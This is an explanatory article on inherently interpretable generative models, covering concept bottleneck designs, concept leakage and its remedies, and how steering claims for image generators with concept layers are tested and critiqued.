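# Inherently interpretable generative models and how their interpretability claims are tested

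## What an inherently interpretable generative model claims

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as photographs of faces, protein sequences or paragraphs of text. Most current ones are neural networks, and their developers can rarely say why a network produced one output rather than another. Developers train an inherently interpretable generative model so that specified parts of its computation serve as the explanation of its output, usually by tying some internal variables to ideas that people recognise, such as "smiling" or "investing". They claim that the explanation is true of the model because it is part of the model. This claim needs to be tested with experiments, which differ in what they can show.

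### What there is to explain

Take a language model. It receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state or hidden representation, which summarises the token there and its context. The model has also learned a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. To score a candidate token it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

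$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W_y$ is the learned list of numbers for token $y$, and $\ell_y$ is that token's logit, a score that a last step turns into a probability. The image generators discussed below transform random noise into a picture layer by layer, and the intermediate lists of numbers are their hidden representations.

Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the entries of the hidden state. A fact such as "this passage is about money" may end up spread over many of them.

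With post-hoc methods, researchers take a finished model and try to work out what the numbers inside it stand for. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained, for example, to tell hidden states from passages that concern money apart from hidden states from passages that don't. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats this gap as typical of post-hoc methods, including sparse autoencoders, which search hidden states for recurring features without any labels. In the built-in approach, designers decide before training which variables people should be able to read, and the training procedure penalises the model when those variables drift from their assigned meaning.

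### The concept bottleneck

Many of the designs in this field descend from a classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a radiologist to be able to check whether a network would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur, so they split the network into two parts. The first part, $g$, takes a knee x-ray and outputs ten numbers, each for a clinical concept such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, $f$, predicts the severity grade from only those ten numbers, which form a layer called the concept bottleneck.

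Training requires x-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the grade $y$ and the concepts $c$. In the joint version of the method, the network minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The task loss $L_Y$ grows when the grade is wrong, the concept loss $L_C$ grows when a concept value differs from the radiologists' value, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the grade. On a grading scale from 0 to 3, the joint model had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate. It did slightly reduce accuracy on a second task, naming 200 bird species from 112 attributes like wing colour, where 19.9% of the answers were wrong against 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also trained probes to recover the same ten concepts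 from the ordinary x-ray network, and these did clearly worse than the bottleneck (a typical concept error of 0.68 against 0.53). This is decent evidence for training a model to predict the concepts, if one knows beforehand which ones matter.

The design also allows corrections at test time. If the network predicts a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as an image artefact, she can overwrite that value, and $f$ then computes a new grade. Correcting just two concepts in this way reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from recorded annotations, not from a radiologist using the system, and Koh and colleagues call for human studies before anyone concludes that a radiologist and the model would work well together in a clinic. Such an intervention also changes a value inside the network, not anything in the knee, so it shows what the model relies on, which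 may or may not be what causes arthritis.

In one control experiment, they set $\lambda$ very low, so that the network was trained mostly to predict the grade. Overwriting its ten concept values with the true ones then made the predictions slightly worse. The network still predicted the grade from the x-ray only through those values, but they no longer represented the concepts they were labeled with.

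### Why generation is harder

A knee grade is a single number, so ten well-chosen concepts can hold most of the relevant information, and the network can discard the rest of the x-ray. An image generator has to fill in every strand of hair and every patch of background. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) extended the design to image generators. They call it unrealistic to expect any list of predefined concepts to be complete for this purpose. Beside the labelled units, or known concepts, they therefore added a block of unlabelled numbers, or unknown concepts, that the model could use in any way. When they removed that block from one of their generators, its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images as a group lie from real ones, rose to 44.1. Their complete models scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on faces.

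Text has the same problem on a larger scale, because a paragraph has a topic, a tone, a grammar and a spelling convention all at once. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, has roughly 33,000 labelled concepts. According to *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief executive (Adebayo, 2024, revised March 2026), the model also has about 100,000 concepts learned without labels and a residual, the part of the representation that neither group accounts for.

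The unlabelled channel is probably unavoidable, but it partly defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had already noticed that if information can bypass the concepts, nobody can cleanly change one concept alone, because the bypass may carry the same concept. In a face generator, the unlabelled channel might encode the shape of the mouth, so switching off "smiling" would leave the smile in place. Ismail and colleagues added a third loss that penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. The opposite fault, concept leakage, occurs when a labelled unit carries information that its label does not describe. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists it as an established weakness of the original design.

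### The argument for building explanations in

Post-hoc tools work on any model, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known argument for building inherently interpretable models instead. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates a black box. If the imitation were perfect, one could discard the black box and use the imitation. Any explanation that still needs the original must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. For example, an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account 10% of the time.

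Matching a model's outputs also isn't enough to explain how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model can use race to match COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

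Rudin rejects as a myth the common view that interpretable models must predict less accurately. She points to a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does with its 130-odd inputs. Her argument is persuasive for tables of meaningful features, where she has mostly worked. Its implications for generators are much less clear, since no one has a similarly short set of rules that can write an essay. In a generator with a concept layer, the network on either side of the layer is about as opaque as before. Rudin's argument is strong because the explanation is the model itself, but in such a generator this is true of only a small part of the computation. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They promise valid answers to specified queries about an output, and they expressly do not claim that people can understand the whole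 of Steerling-8B.

Zachary Lipton had asked for that qualification years earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He complained that researchers used the word "interpretable" as though everyone agreed on its meaning, when it covered several different properties. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through the entire calculation by hand, which he calls simulatability. Each of its parts may have an intuitive meaning, which he calls decomposability. Or its training algorithm may be well understood, so that one can prove it settles on a unique solution. A model can easily have one of these properties without another. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training algorithm, but no human could simulate it. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign depending on whether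 the model's inputs also include age and immune status.

Lipton required anyone who claims a model is interpretable to choose one definition of interpretability and show that the model meets it. By his definitions, no large generator with a concept layer is simulatable. Such a model is at most decomposable at that layer, and only if the layer's labels are correct.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce reasons that sound human, regardless of what the decision was based on. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who reads it beside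 a prediction of reoffending.

A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to what the model did. Imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness. They make no exception for models with built-in explanations: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Researchers once took attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs earlier words, to be a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

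They also regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, and would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. For a named concept, researchers can test whether a unit drives the output by intervening on the model, without relying on human judgement. They still need human judgement to decide whether "smiling" is the right name for that unit, because that depends on what people mean by the word.

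### Four questions

These arguments suggest four things to ask of any such model.

1. Is the named part used?
2. Does changing it do what the explanation predicts?
3. Does its label describe it?
4. How much of the output does it account for?

Madsen and colleagues use five formal conditions that largely overlap with these questions. An image generator with a "smiling" unit illustrates the questions in practice. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) inserted a small network into the middle of a trained face generator. (They call it "post-hoc" because they trained it after the generator, but it becomes part of the generator.) The network converts the generator's hidden representation into a concept vector and back, and the second half of the generator produces the face from the result. The concept vector contains two scores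 for each of eight concepts (for instance, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling"), along with 40 unlabelled numbers.

Every image passes through this vector, including the smiling scores, but the insert could still produce the mouth from the 40 unlabelled numbers alone. To test whether the generator uses the scores, Kulkarni and colleagues took faces without a smile, swapped the two scores and generated the images again. A separate classifier found a smile in 66% of the new images, and human raters found one in 77%. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection doesn't apply here, because the raters judged whether a face smiled, not whether an explanation sounded good. The sample was small, at about 100 images per concept. The results show that the generator uses the scores, and that changing them has the predicted effect in perhaps two-thirds of cases or a little more.

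The success rate doesn't measure whether a "smiling" unit changes anything besides the smile. Kulkarni and colleagues concede that a swap might produce a smiling face with different hair and still count as a success. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) describes similar side effects in face editors, which may add glasses when asked for an older face, and notes that biased training data can link gender and smiling. A unit that added a smile and also made the face more feminine would pass the swap test every time.

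A model can do well on one question and badly on another, as two examples from this paper show. The same generator has a unit for male and female. The unit's reading of the image agrees with human raters 94% of the time, but setting it to "female" produced a female face in only 18% of cases by the raters' count. Kulkarni and colleagues also built a device that takes less compute. It reads the concepts from the hidden representation and steers by adjusting that representation until the reading changes. It produced smiles 77% of the time, more than the plain swap did by the classifier's count. Although it steers well, the generator runs exactly the same without it, so it isn't part of the model's own computation, and they do not class it as inherently interpretable.

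The eight labelled concepts include lipstick, high cheekbones and an open mouth, but none concerns the background or the light, so the unlabelled numbers have to represent those. In a language model, the labelled concepts' share of the output can be calculated. If the hidden state is the sum of a known part, an unknown part and a residual, the logit splits the same way, because it is a sum of products. For example, if a token's logit is 10, with 2 from labelled concepts, 7 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the residual, a list of the labelled concepts behind that token could be correct in every entry and describe only a fifth of the logit. Real contributions can also be negative, which makes shares harder to state.

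## How labelled concepts come to carry hidden information

Even an accurate share of the logit is misleading if the unit behind it carries more information than its label describes. This fault is called concept leakage, and researchers first measured it in bottleneck classifiers like the knee model. Leakage is easier to detect in a classifier than in a generator because each image has one right answer and a known list of true concepts.

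### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two bird species with a single unit for "has wings". Both species have wings, so the true concept is 1 for every photograph and doesn't help. But the unit outputs a probability, and suppose that training has left it at 0.91 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. A person reads both values as "yes". The next layer can still use the difference, for instance by computing

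$$p(\text{second species}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(c - 0.95)}}$$

where $c$ is the unit's output. The result is 0.12 for birds of the first species and 0.88 for birds of the second, so the classifier names every bird correctly. Now a user confirms that each bird has wings and sets the unit to 1. The formula gives 0.92 every time, and the classifier always answers "second species". If the two species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the user supplied only true information.

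Joint training encourages such codes. With the usual logarithmic loss, giving half the birds the lower value adds about 0.04 to the average concept loss but reduces the average task loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.13. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same kind of code with two units: a network could rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, though both animals have fur and a tail.

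The usual formal definition relies on mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets it out, a unit $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the task $Y$ when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept. In the example the right side is 0 bits and the left side is 1 bit. A unit can also leak information about another concept, as when "has wings" reveals the colour of the beak.

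### Bottlenecks with missing or irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the knee-grading model with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck, taking each concept in turn. They compared each model with an oracle, a predictor that receives the radiologists' true value for that concept. The oracles had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models, whose single unit was nominally one clinical sign, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, only slightly worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts.

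They also trained the two stages separately. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first and the second stage learns from its outputs. In independent training, the second stage learns from the annotators' true values. Both methods gave errors much closer to the oracles', which suggests that joint training causes the gap.

Concepts can also carry hidden information in a sequentially trained model. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained such a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. The true concept labels would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%. The predicted probability of "is a four" depends on how far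 an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so two digits that are plainly not fours can still get different values, and the second stage learned to use those values.

A model can classify images accurately even from meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random dividing planes through the space of images and called each side a concept. With 100 such concepts, a model using the concept probabilities classified 92% of the digits correctly, compared with 99% for a network given all the pixels. High accuracy through a concept layer therefore doesn't show that the concepts are relevant to the task.

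Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. Knowing the signs of only two numbers allows 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when the signs agree and a guess when they differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only those two signs exceeded 90%. When the researchers added an unlabelled third unit, it did not reliably encode the missing sign, and in some runs it held information about the labelled ones.

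They also tried concept whitening, a method that forces units to be uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from the units meant for others. Uncorrelated variables can depend on each other. For example, if $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, but $x$ determines $x^2$.

### Which pixels a concept unit depends on

A saliency map marks the pixels that a unit's value is most sensitive to. Margeloiu and colleagues drew these maps for bird photographs. For "wing pattern" the marked pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" three methods all failed to pick out the leg. This happened in both the joint and the independent model, so separate training doesn't prevent it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that a model could predict a short bill when the bill wasn't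 visible.

This evidence is weaker than the accuracy tests. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may be ill-suited to bottlenecks. The data also partly explain the result, since every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whether or not the labelled part is visible. Training on such labels encourages a network to recognise the species first and infer the leg colour from it. "Leg colour" would still be a misleading name for a unit that worked this way.

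### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1, making it hard rather than soft, before passing it on. In the wings example, the next layer would then receive the same input for both species. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on 200 bird species, counting the concepts as correct only if all 112 were correct.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
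|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the weakest concept loss almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it still identified most of the birds. When Havasi and colleagues filled in the true concept values, the soft joint and sequential models got worse, as in the worked example, while the hard and independently trained models improved. Leakage doesn't always have this effect, since corrections helped the joint knee model of Koh and colleagues.

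Models with plain hard concepts were about three points less accurate than the best soft model. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that difference with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another and can learn, for instance, that fur rules out scales. Their timings imply that training took about five times as long on the bird dataset.

Rounding also limits leakage but doesn't rule it out. A hard unit passes at most one bit, but eight bits are enough to give each of 200 species its own number, and a bottleneck may have a hundred units. With Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts, the hard version still reached 78% at 100 concepts.

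If the list of concepts is incomplete, a hard model has to do without whatever is missing. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unlabelled binary units, along with a score for how much the labelled concepts cover:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

This is the information that the concepts $c$ hold about the answer $y$, divided by the information that the concepts and the input $x$ together hold about $y$. For a classifier, it approximates how much of the output the named part accounts for. The model with the side channel matched the accuracy of leaky models trained on the same partial concept lists, and correcting concepts still worked. Users can also switch the side channel off, which lowers accuracy. The drawbacks are a partial explanation and slower training. On hospital records, one pass through the data took 309 seconds, compared with 24 for a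 soft model.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions as the bottleneck. A frozen model that handles both images and text writes several captions for a picture, a filter removes class names, and a separate classifier sees only the remaining words. Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, which seems too strong. The classifier can't shape the captions during training, but a caption can hold far more than a hundred bits, and a captioning model that recognises a species could describe it in habitual phrases that identify it, even mentioning parts the photograph doesn't show.

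Another approach is to penalise the information itself. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train classifiers to maximise

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Z$ the hidden representation, $C$ the concept layer and $Y$ the label. The first two terms favour concepts that the hidden representation supports and that predict the label. The last term penalises everything the concepts retain about the image, and $\beta$ sets its strength. On the bird images, the penalty lowered a score for impurity within single units from 4.7 to 2.0 in the soft joint model and raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. When the concept list was made incomplete by removing its most predictive half, the penalty reduced the impurity score proportionally less, from 16.3 to about 13.2.

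Galliamov and colleagues also found their comparison of six values of $\beta$ inconclusive. Plain models sometimes kept less information about the image than the penalised ones, although the penalty should have the opposite effect. The researchers' explanation is that the plain models also discard useful information. Their baselines were low too. An unpenalised, independently trained hard model classified 64.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.5% for Havasi and colleagues' hard model. The training recipe seems to matter more here than the penalty.

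### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and its explanations are partial anyway. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and leaves each concept's own information in the part that a user changes. To encourage this he adds a loss that fills in the true concepts during training and penalises wrong answers:

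$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \big]$$

The main example is a model with 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. It correctly identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts, though the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy further, but corrections barely affected a similar model without the extra loss.

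This is good evidence that leakage and working interventions can coexist. Espinosa Zarlenga gives weaker evidence that the model is no less interpretable. He shows that, for each species, about four of the five largest weights in the last layer are the same as in the model without leakage. But the five largest weights can belong to labelled concepts while hundreds of small ones together determine the answer, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. He also does not resolve the concern that leakage makes it easier for a model to rely on accidental correlations, which he regards as a general problem of neural networks.

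### Wrong labels without leakage

A unit can also fail by tracking the wrong thing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies bottlenecks that developers add to a trained, frozen network. The developers learn a projection from the network's hidden representation to concept scores, then train a new classifier on those scores. Since few datasets come with concept labels, they usually learn the projection from other images or from labels supplied by a model that relates images to text. In the paper, scores are "faithful" if they match the true concepts in the images at hand, meaning that each unit's label describes what the unit tracks.

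They first replaced the learned projections with random ones. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, the random projections did nearly as well as named concepts when the bottleneck was the same size. They then used artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures, and fed the concept scores to both the usual trained classifier and an oracle that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. With a projection learned from visually different images, the trained classifier scored 100% and the oracle 21%. With labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, the trained classifier again scored 100%, and the oracle scored 4%, barely above chance. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for wrong concept scores.

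Random label errors did little harm because they average out in training, unlike systematic errors such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water. The oracle still reached 98% after Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true labels at random. They propose detecting systematic errors by correlating label errors with the network's hidden representation. This measure needs more work before it can be used to choose a labelling model, because it ranked Grounding DINO as the best of three even though the oracle did worst with Grounding DINO's concepts.

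### What carries over to generators

All these experiments used classifiers, but leakage doesn't depend on the output being a class. An image decoder can use the difference between 0.91 and 0.99 as easily as a classifier can, and training a generator probably favours leakage more, because no list of concepts covers a whole face or paragraph. The unreliability of Mahinpei and colleagues' spare unit is a concern for every generator with unknown concepts. Their whitening result also raises doubt about overlap penalties like the one Ismail and colleagues use, since two parts can pass a simple test for overlap and still share information. Systematic label errors are a risk for any generator whose concept labels come from another model.

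The amount of leakage found in the knee model can't be assumed for generators. Comparing the knee model with an oracle that grades knees from true concepts exposed its leakage, but that test has no direct equivalent for a face generator, because there is no single correct face for eight true concepts. These papers also don't show that a generator's output would be good enough to use with hard concepts or the information penalty. For text, the developers of Steerling-8B replaced some of the model's concept estimates with annotated ones during training, which resembles independent training, and other developers train an adversary to remove concept information from the unlabelled part.

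Damage from an intervention is also harder to notice in a generator. Overwriting a leaky unit in a classifier causes countable errors, but in a face generator it may cause only the kind of side effects that Kulkarni and colleagues' swap test misses.

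## Image generators with a concept layer

Most later work on interpretable image generators starts from the design that Ismail and colleagues published in 2024. In their generator, a pre-concept network turns the input into a hidden representation $h$. A concept layer then converts $h$ into a set of embeddings (short lists of numbers), and a post-concept network generates the image from them.

### Known and unknown embeddings

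In the knee model, each concept was a single number. Here the layer computes two embeddings from $h$ for every concept, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent". A small network reads both and estimates the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the concept is present. The layer then passes on a blend:

$$w_i = \hat{c}_i\, w_i^+ + (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, w_i^-$$

An additional unlabelled embedding, $w_{k+1}$, holds the unknown concepts. The post-concept network receives it alongside the $k$ labelled ones. A user steers the generator by overwriting $\hat{c}_i$, for instance with 1 to turn "smiling" on, and the layer computes a new blend.

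The paired embeddings come from the concept embedding model, a classifier that Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. An embedding can hold more information than a single number, including information unrelated to its concept. Suppose two entries of the "smiling" embedding are 1 and $q$ in the "present" version and -1 and $q$ in the "absent" version, where $q$ encodes hair colour. At a probability of 0.9, the layer passes on 0.8 and $q$. Overwriting the probability changes only the first entry, so the control works as labelled, but the embedding still carries hair colour. Espinosa Zarlenga now uses the concept embedding model as a "highly leaky baseline". In a single training run, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that the model leaked about twice as much information about the task as a plain bottleneck did.

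### The three losses and the position of the layer

Ismail and colleagues train all three parts together by minimising

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the added terms. The task loss is the one the generator would have had anyway. It differs between the three families of generator they used, and so does the position of the layer.

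A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a latent vector $z$, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. Its loss is

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

The first term of the loss keeps the latent vectors close to a standard random distribution, so that the decoder can later generate images from random vectors. The second term penalises bad reconstructions. The concept layer is the first layer of the decoder.

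In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator $G$ produces images and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN normally starts from pure noise, which has no concept labels. Ismail and colleagues therefore added an encoder that maps labelled photographs to latent vectors, and combined the first VAE term with the usual adversarial one:

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

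The generator takes the concept layer's output as its input. StyleGAN2, a larger GAN, first transforms its noise with a separate network, and the concept layer comes directly after that network.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the correct result of a step, summed over the steps:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mu(x^t, t) - \hat{\mu}(x^t, x^0)\big\|^2$$

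Here $x^0$ is the clean image and $x^t$ is the same image with $t$ steps of noise added. The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a compact representation and then expands it again, and the concept layer sits just after the middle. This position is a weakness because a standard U-Net has shortcut connections that copy detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half, so part of the image bypasses the concept layer unless the designer removes those connections. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* raises a different objection, that a bottleneck inside the network suits single-pass generators better than models that run through a sequence of steps.

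The concept loss is the usual one for yes-or-no labels $c_i$:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[c_i \log \hat{c}_i + (1 - c_i)\log(1 - \hat{c}_i)\big]$$

The orthogonality loss is meant to stop the unlabelled embedding from duplicating the labelled ones. For one image it is the average absolute cosine similarity between them:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|w_i \cdot w_{k+1}|}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_{k+1}\|}$$

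The penalty is 0 when the unlabelled embedding is at right angles to every labelled one, but vectors at right angles can hold the same information. For example, let $s$ be 1 for a smile and -1 for no smile, and let the labelled embedding be $(s, 0)$ and the unlabelled one $(0, s)$. The penalty is always 0, although $s$ can be read from either embedding, and the post-concept network could draw the mouth from the unlabelled one alone. The penalty did help in practice, as the success rate of steering on faces fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without it. Madsen and colleagues reused the division into known and unknown channels in Steerling-8B.

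### How often steering works

Ismail and colleagues measured steering on CelebA, a set of small celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, and on photographs of birds, with ten attributes. They compared the concept layer with conventional conditional generators, which take the desired labels as an extra input or are guided by a classifier. To score a method, they trained a classifier for each concept on real images and collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier didn't detect the concept. They then turned the concept on and counted how often the classifier detected it.

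| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 21.3% (18.5%) | 25.6% (9.2%) | 23.1% (2.9%) |
| Diffusion model | 14.8% (2.7%) | 13.8% (7.2%) | 12.6% (5.4%) |
| VAE | 10.7% (1.2%) | 16.3% (5.9%) | 15.5% (5.3%) |

The best conventional method is in brackets. The paper's abstract claims that steering is in some cases ten times more effective, and the text gives diffusion models and VAEs on bird images as those cases. The introduction also links the figure to large numbers of concepts. The ratios to the best conventional method are about 5.5 for the diffusion model on birds, 9 for the VAE on birds and 8 for the GAN with 40 face concepts. All other ratios are between 1.2 and 3. "Ten times" is therefore a generous rounding of the best cases, where the ratios are high largely because the conventional methods rarely succeed. Absolute success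 rates can also remain low, at 11% for one VAE.

An experiment that Ismail and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests a baseline for these scores. When they removed the concept loss from the face GAN, nothing tied its units to their labels any longer, yet turning a unit on still counted as a success 11.0% of the time, presumably because any large change to a face will sometimes add a smile. Compared with that, 25.6% is a real effect, but the conventional GANs scored around 9%, no better than this baseline, so they may not have been well tuned. The diffusion model's 13.8% may not be far above its own baseline either.

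Success rates also varied widely between concepts. In the GAN with the concept layer, the switch for "male" worked 54% of the time and the switch for an open mouth 8%, compared with 13.5% for a conventional GAN. The advantage of the concept layer shrinks when users change several concepts at once. With five concepts, the GAN with the concept layer reached 36% and the best conventional GAN 55%, though the diffusion model and the VAE kept their lead.

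A classifier does the scoring, so its errors affect the result. Ismail and colleagues required at least 98% accuracy on held-out real images, which is surprisingly high for labels such as "attractive" and "high cheekbones" that they call subjective. A classifier that wrongly finds a concept in 2% of images would give a score of 2% to a switch that redraws the face without ever adding the concept, and that is more than the conventional VAE scored on birds. The error rate may be higher on generated images, because the classifier was trained on photographs. Bias is a greater worry than this error rate. If nearly everyone with lipstick in the training photographs is a woman, the classifier may partly respond to feminine features, and a switch that feminises faces would score well as a lipstick switch.

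The layer hardly affected image quality. For randomly generated, unsteered faces, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) went from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. Ismail and colleagues also trained a StyleGAN2 on large, detailed portraits and a diffusion model on pictures with 155 concepts, including artistic styles, but for these they show examples of steering without giving success rates. The method needs labelled training images, although labelling about a fifth of them was enough to match the result with all of them labelled.

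### Reading and debugging the model

Ismail and colleagues also use the concept probabilities to explain the image, treating the concepts with the highest probabilities as the ones that mattered most. This doesn't follow from the formula for the blend. The probability is an estimate of whether a concept is in the image, not of how much the concept contributed to it. When the probability is near 0, the blend includes $w_i^-$ almost in full, so a face without glasses may depend on the "glasses" embedding as much as a face with them.

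To check the probabilities, they overwrote two concepts in 50 generated samples and inspected the results themselves. For the face VAE, the images matched the new settings of "male" and "smiling" 87% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the classifier's scores of 14% for "male" and 19% for "smiling" on the same type of model. Even if half of the faces already had the requested feature, a success rate of 17% on the other half would give a match of less than 60%.

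The debugging experiment compared a model trained on correct concept labels with one trained on random labels. The second model's concept accuracy on held-out images never rose above chance, so a developer who watched the accuracy curve would notice the fault. Random labels are easy to detect this way, though, because nothing in the images predicts them. A network can learn a systematic labeling error, and its accuracy curve will look fine if the held-out labels contain the same error.

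They also tested systematic errors. In the training data for a diffusion model with four concepts, they swapped the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, and added 1,000 pictures of cups of water labeled "empty". The trained model then produced pictures in Van Gogh's style when they turned "Kinkade" on, and full cups for "empty". The mismatch between the settings and the picture led them to the faulty labels. The concept names help a developer see which part of the training data to inspect. But a person still has to notice that the picture is wrong, and typing the painter's name into an ordinary text-to-image model trained on the same data would probably have exposed the swap too. The researchers also knew which faults to look for, because they had planted them.

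### Adding the layer to a finished generator

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to avoid training a generator from scratch. They freeze a finished one, split it into two halves $g_1$ and $g_2$, and train only the inserted network, a concept autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ produces the concept vector from the output of $g_1$, and its decoder $D$ prepares the input for $g_2$:

$$x' = g_2\big(D(E(g_1(z)))\big)$$

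Reconstruction losses keep the new representation and the new image close to the originals. A concept loss trains the encoder to match a labelling model's output for the original image. For the last two losses, the training procedure swaps the two scores of a random concept and generates the altered image. One loss penalises the autoencoder if the labelling model doesn't detect the requested change, and the other does so if the encoder can't recover the change from the altered representation.

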